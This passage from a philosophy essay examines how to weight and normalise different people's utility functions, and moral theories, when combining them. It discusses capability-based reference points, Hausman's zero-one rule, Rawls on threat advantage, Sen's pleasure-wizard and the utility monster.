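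Suppose a stranger who can plant 10,900 hectares moves to the village of ten, where nine people can plant 1 hectare and one can plant 91. The stranger has no interest in woodland and never plants a tree. The table shows the weight of u relative to v before and after the stranger arrives. The last column shows what would happen if the stranger instead joined a million people with the same mix of abilities as the village.

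| Reference | Before | After, in the village | After, among a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable person | 0.011 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |
| Person of mean capability | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0.091 |
| Weights averaged over everyone | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Typical person | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the most capable person is the reference, adding the stranger reduces the relative weight of u by a factor of nearly 120, however many other people there are. If Ann holds u and Bob holds v, Bob would therefore have a good reason to want the stranger there. If the person of mean capability is the reference, the weight changes almost as much in a village but hardly at all in a large population. Averaging the weights instead of the abilities limits the change to about 5% even in the village, and using the median prevents it entirely.

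Bargaining theorists have a related condition called population monotonicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) defines it as the requirement that the arrival or departure of claimants never make some of the others better off and some worse off. The Nash solution violates it. The stranger's effect on Ann and Bob is harder to defend than such a violation, because the stranger, unlike a new claimant, doesn't want a share.

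The median passes the newcomer test, but a version of the sisters' argument applies to it. Suppose two people have the same values and abilities but live in different villages. The typical villager can plant 1 hectare in the first village and 10 in the second. The relative weight of u is then 0.5 for the person in the first village and 0.091 for the person in the second. They differ only in what their neighbours can do, not in what they value or how strongly. Taking everyone alive as the population would give them the same weights, but someone with the same values who lived a century later, among people with better machines, would still get different weights.

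The first premise therefore counts against every reference that uses anybody's abilities. Someone who rejects own reference because of the sisters but adopts the typical person needs a reason why a neighbour's machine may affect the weights when their own may not. One possible practical reason is that a common reference gives the same answer to everyone who has to decide together, and nobody can change the median much by becoming stronger or weaker.

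### Every conceivable outcome

We could keep capability out of the weights entirely by measuring each function's range over every conceivable outcome. But u would then have an infinite range, and dividing by it would give u zero weight.

Two unbounded functions have no definite relative weight. Suppose one counts hectares of woodland and the other counts songbirds. If we stop counting at a million of each, a hectare matters as much as one songbird. If we stop at a million hectares and a billion songbirds, a hectare matters as much as 1,000 songbirds. Someone who always wants more of both has no preference that favours one pair of limits over the other.

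A limit makes the weights definite, but somebody has to choose it. If we set it at the 1,000 hectares of woodland the village has room for, the relative weight of u is about 0.001. If we set it at the Earth's whole land area, about 15 billion hectares, the weight is about 1 in 15 billion. Setting the limit at what is physically possible also makes the weights depend on capability again, because we must then ask what an agent with no rivals and no shortage of tools could achieve.

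### Hausman's argument for the zero-one rule

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended a version of range normalisation that doesn't depend on what anyone can do. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, published in 1995, he considers the view that people's well-being consists in how far the world satisfies their preferences, whatever they feel about it. Each person's scale runs from the worst to the best of everything they have conceived. Hausman argues that anyone who holds this view must accept that two people at the top of their scales are equally well off, and that two people at the bottom are too. (A summary of the paper, which the language model Claude wrote and Grilo (2026) posted online, has Hausman's endorsement as accurate.)

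Suppose Ira and Jill are both at the bottom, where the world doesn't satisfy their preferences at all. To claim that Jill is still worse off, we would have to appeal to something other than preference satisfaction, such as how miserable she feels.

Hausman also considers a case in which Jill's preferences come to match Ira's exactly while she stays at the bottom. They now have the same preferences and the same lack of satisfaction, so they must be equally well off. If Jill had been worse off than Ira before, her well-being must have increased, even though her preferences are no more satisfied than they were.

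Other defenders of the rule, such as John Isbell and Uzi Segal, present it as a matter of fairness. According to Fleurbaey and Zuber, they claim only that society should treat the best option as if it meant the same thing to everyone, not that it actually does. Hausman's argument needs no premise about fairness, but it does need bounded utility functions, since otherwise there is an infinite distance above and below every outcome. Hausman thinks few people's preferences come close to meeting this requirement.

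The scale also depends on what a person can imagine. Suppose Ann's life scores 60 on her utility function, and the worst and best lives she has ever conceived score 0 and 100, so her normalised score is 0.6. She then reads a novel about a life that she would score at 200. Her normalised score drops to 0.3, although nothing else in her life has changed. Two people who differ only in their ability to imagine good lives can therefore get different weights, much like Cora and Dina.

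Hausman accepts that people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off, but he blames the theory that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, which his paper is meant to refute. He therefore defends the zero-one rule only as a consequence of a view he rejects.

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* (1996), Ruth Weintraub replied that his arguments for the rule fail. She also questioned his assumption that a conception of well-being is untenable if it doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people. She argues that this assumption, if correct, also counts against other plausible conceptions of the good. In *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires* (2019), Barrett defends the view that well-being consists in satisfying preferences or desires, and argues that the way to make comparisons possible is to distinguish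 preferences from desires.

Another reply accepts Hausman's reasoning but rejects its starting point. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, describes two people who each have the option they would choose above all others, though one is depressed and the other is happy. Even if we could read their minds, the zero-one rule would require us to call them equally well off. Sevilla concludes that comparisons of well-being must consider how people evaluate their lives, which their choices don't fully reveal.

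A commenter on Grilo's post was troubled that moving one bacterium from its worst state to its best would count for as much as doing the same for a human. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have morally relevant preferences, but conceded that the rule probably gives animals and humans the same weight.

Hausman and Sevilla agree that a theory based only on preferences or choices leads to the zero-one rule, and both reject the theory. Someone who agrees with them can still use range normalisation, but needs a different reason for it, such as fairness.

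### Power and fair agreements

When the utility functions belong to different people, there are two main reasons to let power affect the weights. First, people who can do well alone will refuse an agreement that makes them worse off, as Bob would if he had to give up 4.5 of his 10 units. Second, a powerful party may represent many people, as Armstrong's galactic republic does, and they could fairly complain if together they counted for no more than one slug.

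But this complaint is really about numbers. In *Justice as Fairness* (1958), the philosopher John Rawls lets "person" mean nations, firms and churches as well as individuals. Suppose a church with 1,000 poor members is in a dispute with a firm that has one rich owner. Weighting them by power favours the firm, whereas weighting them by the number of people they represent gives the church 1,000 times the firm's weight. We should weight each party by the number of people it represents if we want to be fair to those people.

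Rawls also denied that bargaining strength is a basis for justice. He discussed an example from the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, in which Luke plays the piano, Matthew plays the trumpet, and each would rather play while the other is silent. If they can't agree, both will play at once. This is the worst outcome for Luke, but Matthew prefers it to silence. Because Matthew has less to lose if they don't agree, he has what game theorists call a threat advantage. Braithwaite's analysis gave Matthew 26 evenings of playing to Luke's 17.

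Rawls then changed the instruments. Suppose Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. On Braithwaite's analysis, it would now be fair for Matthew to play as often as he liked. Rawls commented that "to each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness."

We can work out how much the threat is worth from the utilities that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for this case:

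| Who plays | Luke's utility | Matthew's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Luke alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 1/9 |
| Neither | 1/6 | 0 |

If both play whenever they fail to agree, the Nash solution gives Matthew 13 evenings out of 14, or 93%. If both had to stay silent until they agreed, his share would fall to 29 out of 42, or 69%. His tolerance of noise therefore gains him about a quarter of the evenings.

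Both utility functions already run from 0 to 1, so we can also add them without considering threats. The total is 1.5 when Matthew plays alone and 1.22 when Luke does, because Luke minds listening to Matthew less than Matthew minds listening to Luke. A relative utilitarian would therefore let Matthew play every evening, even though the sum gives both men equal weight.

Rawls has people agree in advance on principles for judging complaints. They must keep to these principles later, when their circumstances may be quite different. People who might later find themselves in Luke's position have a reason to reject a principle that rewards threats. But Rawls assumes that the parties are equal enough in power and ability that none can normally dominate the others. A party that could dominate the others may see no reason to accept such principles.

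The philosopher David Gauthier modelled morality as a bargain between people with partly conflicting interests, who look for rules that each of them benefits from following. On his view, the powerful would have no reason to comply with a rule that left them worse off than they would be without it.

The need for acceptance limits which agreements will last. This matters a great deal for two countries negotiating a treaty, since either can walk away, but less for a town council that can tax Bob whether or not he likes its budget. In both cases, a party's ability to refuse does not show that its wishes deserve more weight when we ask which outcome would be fair.

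### Disability and the utility monster

Own reference gives more weight to people who can achieve little, so it might seem to help the disadvantaged. We can test this with a case from *Equality of What?* (Sen 1979), in which a disabled person gets half as much utility from any income as a "pleasure-wizard". A utilitarian dividing income between them would give the disabled person less. The disabled person would then be worse off in two ways, with a lower income and less utility from any given income.

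Suppose they have £100,000 to share. The pleasure-wizard's utility is the square root of his income in thousands of pounds, and her utility is half the square root of hers.

| Aim | Her income | His income | Her utility | His utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of utilities | £20,000 | £80,000 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| Largest sum after range normalisation | £50,000 | £50,000 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Equal utilities | £80,000 | £20,000 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

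Range normalisation over the same incomes removes the factor of a half from her utility function, so they receive equal incomes. But both then have a normalised score of 0.71, and we can no longer see that she has only half his utility. Anyone who wants to compensate her for the disability would need the original figures.

Sen accepts that a disabled person may well gain more than others from an extra pound, for instance if it helps to pay for a wheelchair, and that even maximising a simple sum of utilities would then mean giving her more money. His objection concerns people who have less utility and also gain less from each extra pound.

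He also considers whether the utilitarian could avoid this problem by scaling everyone's utility so that equal gains are equally important morally. Someone who wanted to help the disabled person could then give her utility function a larger multiplier. Sen thinks this version of utilitarianism would meet little resistance, "mainly because it says so little". We would have to decide how important her needs were before we could scale her utility, so the scaled sum couldn't help us decide how important they were.

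With own reference, her share would depend on her earning power. Suppose each range runs from earning nothing to the most the person could earn, and the pleasure-wizard could earn £100,000. If she could earn £25,000, she would get 80% of whatever they shared, a split that happens to equalise their utilities. If she could earn £100,000, she would get 50%, and if she could earn £400,000, she would get 20%. Her disability is the same in all three cases, so own reference compensates her for low earning power rather than for the disability.

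Robert Nozick's utility monster is an extreme version of the pleasure-wizard. Suppose the monster gets 1,000 times as much utility from any income as the pleasure-wizard does. Maximising the unscaled sum would then give the monster £1 million for every £1 the pleasure-wizard received. Range normalisation would give them equal incomes.

That seems a good result if the monster is exaggerating, or if we think intense feelings shouldn't entitle anyone to so much. But suppose the monster also feels pain 1,000 times as intensely as anyone else, and there is only one dose of painkiller. After range normalisation, we could no longer see how much more the monster needs it. Dividing by the range removes any constant factor, whether it comes from a disability, a talent for pleasure, an exaggeration or a sensitivity to pain. We should want to remove some of these factors and keep others, and we need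 information from outside the normalised functions to tell which is which.

Range normalisation can also hide differences in need between ordinary people. Fleurbaey and Zuber mention an example by the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which a rich person and a poor person gamble over $1. If the only outcomes that count are winning and losing the dollar, range normalisation treats the win as equally important to both.

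### Fairness to values and theories

Fairness is a reason to limit the monster's share because other people would otherwise go without. It is less clear that we can treat a moral theory unfairly. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposes to normalise moral theories in much the same way as the utility functions of opposing agents, so that theories which favour large populations don't automatically outweigh the others.

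Such theories can dominate even when we think they are probably false. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that as more lives are at stake, weighting theories by our confidence in them increasingly favours the options that rank best under total utilitarianism and related views that count only well-being above some critical level.

Suppose someone has a 1% degree of belief in total utilitarianism and 99% in average utilitarianism. Both theories are scaled so that one more unit of well-being for each of today's 8 billion people is worth 8 billion. Everyone alive has a well-being of 6, and a policy would create 160 billion more people with a well-being of 5. Total utilitarianism values the policy at 5 × 160 billion = 800 billion, and 1% of that is 8 billion. The policy would lower average well-being by about 0.95, so average utilitarianism values it at about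 −7.6 billion, and 99% of that is about −7.5 billion. The weighted gain is larger than the weighted loss, so the policy goes ahead, although the person is almost sure that it makes the world worse.

Total utilitarianism is like a utility monster here, but the comparison is imperfect because average utilitarianism, unlike a person, has no life to lose when we ignore it. If total utilitarianism is true, the 160 billion possible people matter, and reducing the theory's weight may count against creating them, so being fair to theories could mean neglecting what matters most.

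Someone may also limit a theory's influence because they find it almost incredible and think it unreasonable to let it control their life, or because they don't trust their own estimate of how much is at stake if it is true. Armstrong gives similarly practical reasons for keeping even a weak preference when an AI combines one person's values. In *Synthesising divergent preferences*, he argues that a weak preference makes little difference to most decisions, so there is little downside to keeping it. He also thinks that most AI catastrophes involve utility functions that are too simple. Neither reason depends on the idea that discarding a preference would wrong it.

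None of these reasons supports letting a believer's own capability affect the weights. If Cora and Dina had the same evidence about total utilitarianism, they should find it equally credible. Dina's machinery would let her do more about whichever theory she accepted, but it is not evidence about which theory is true.
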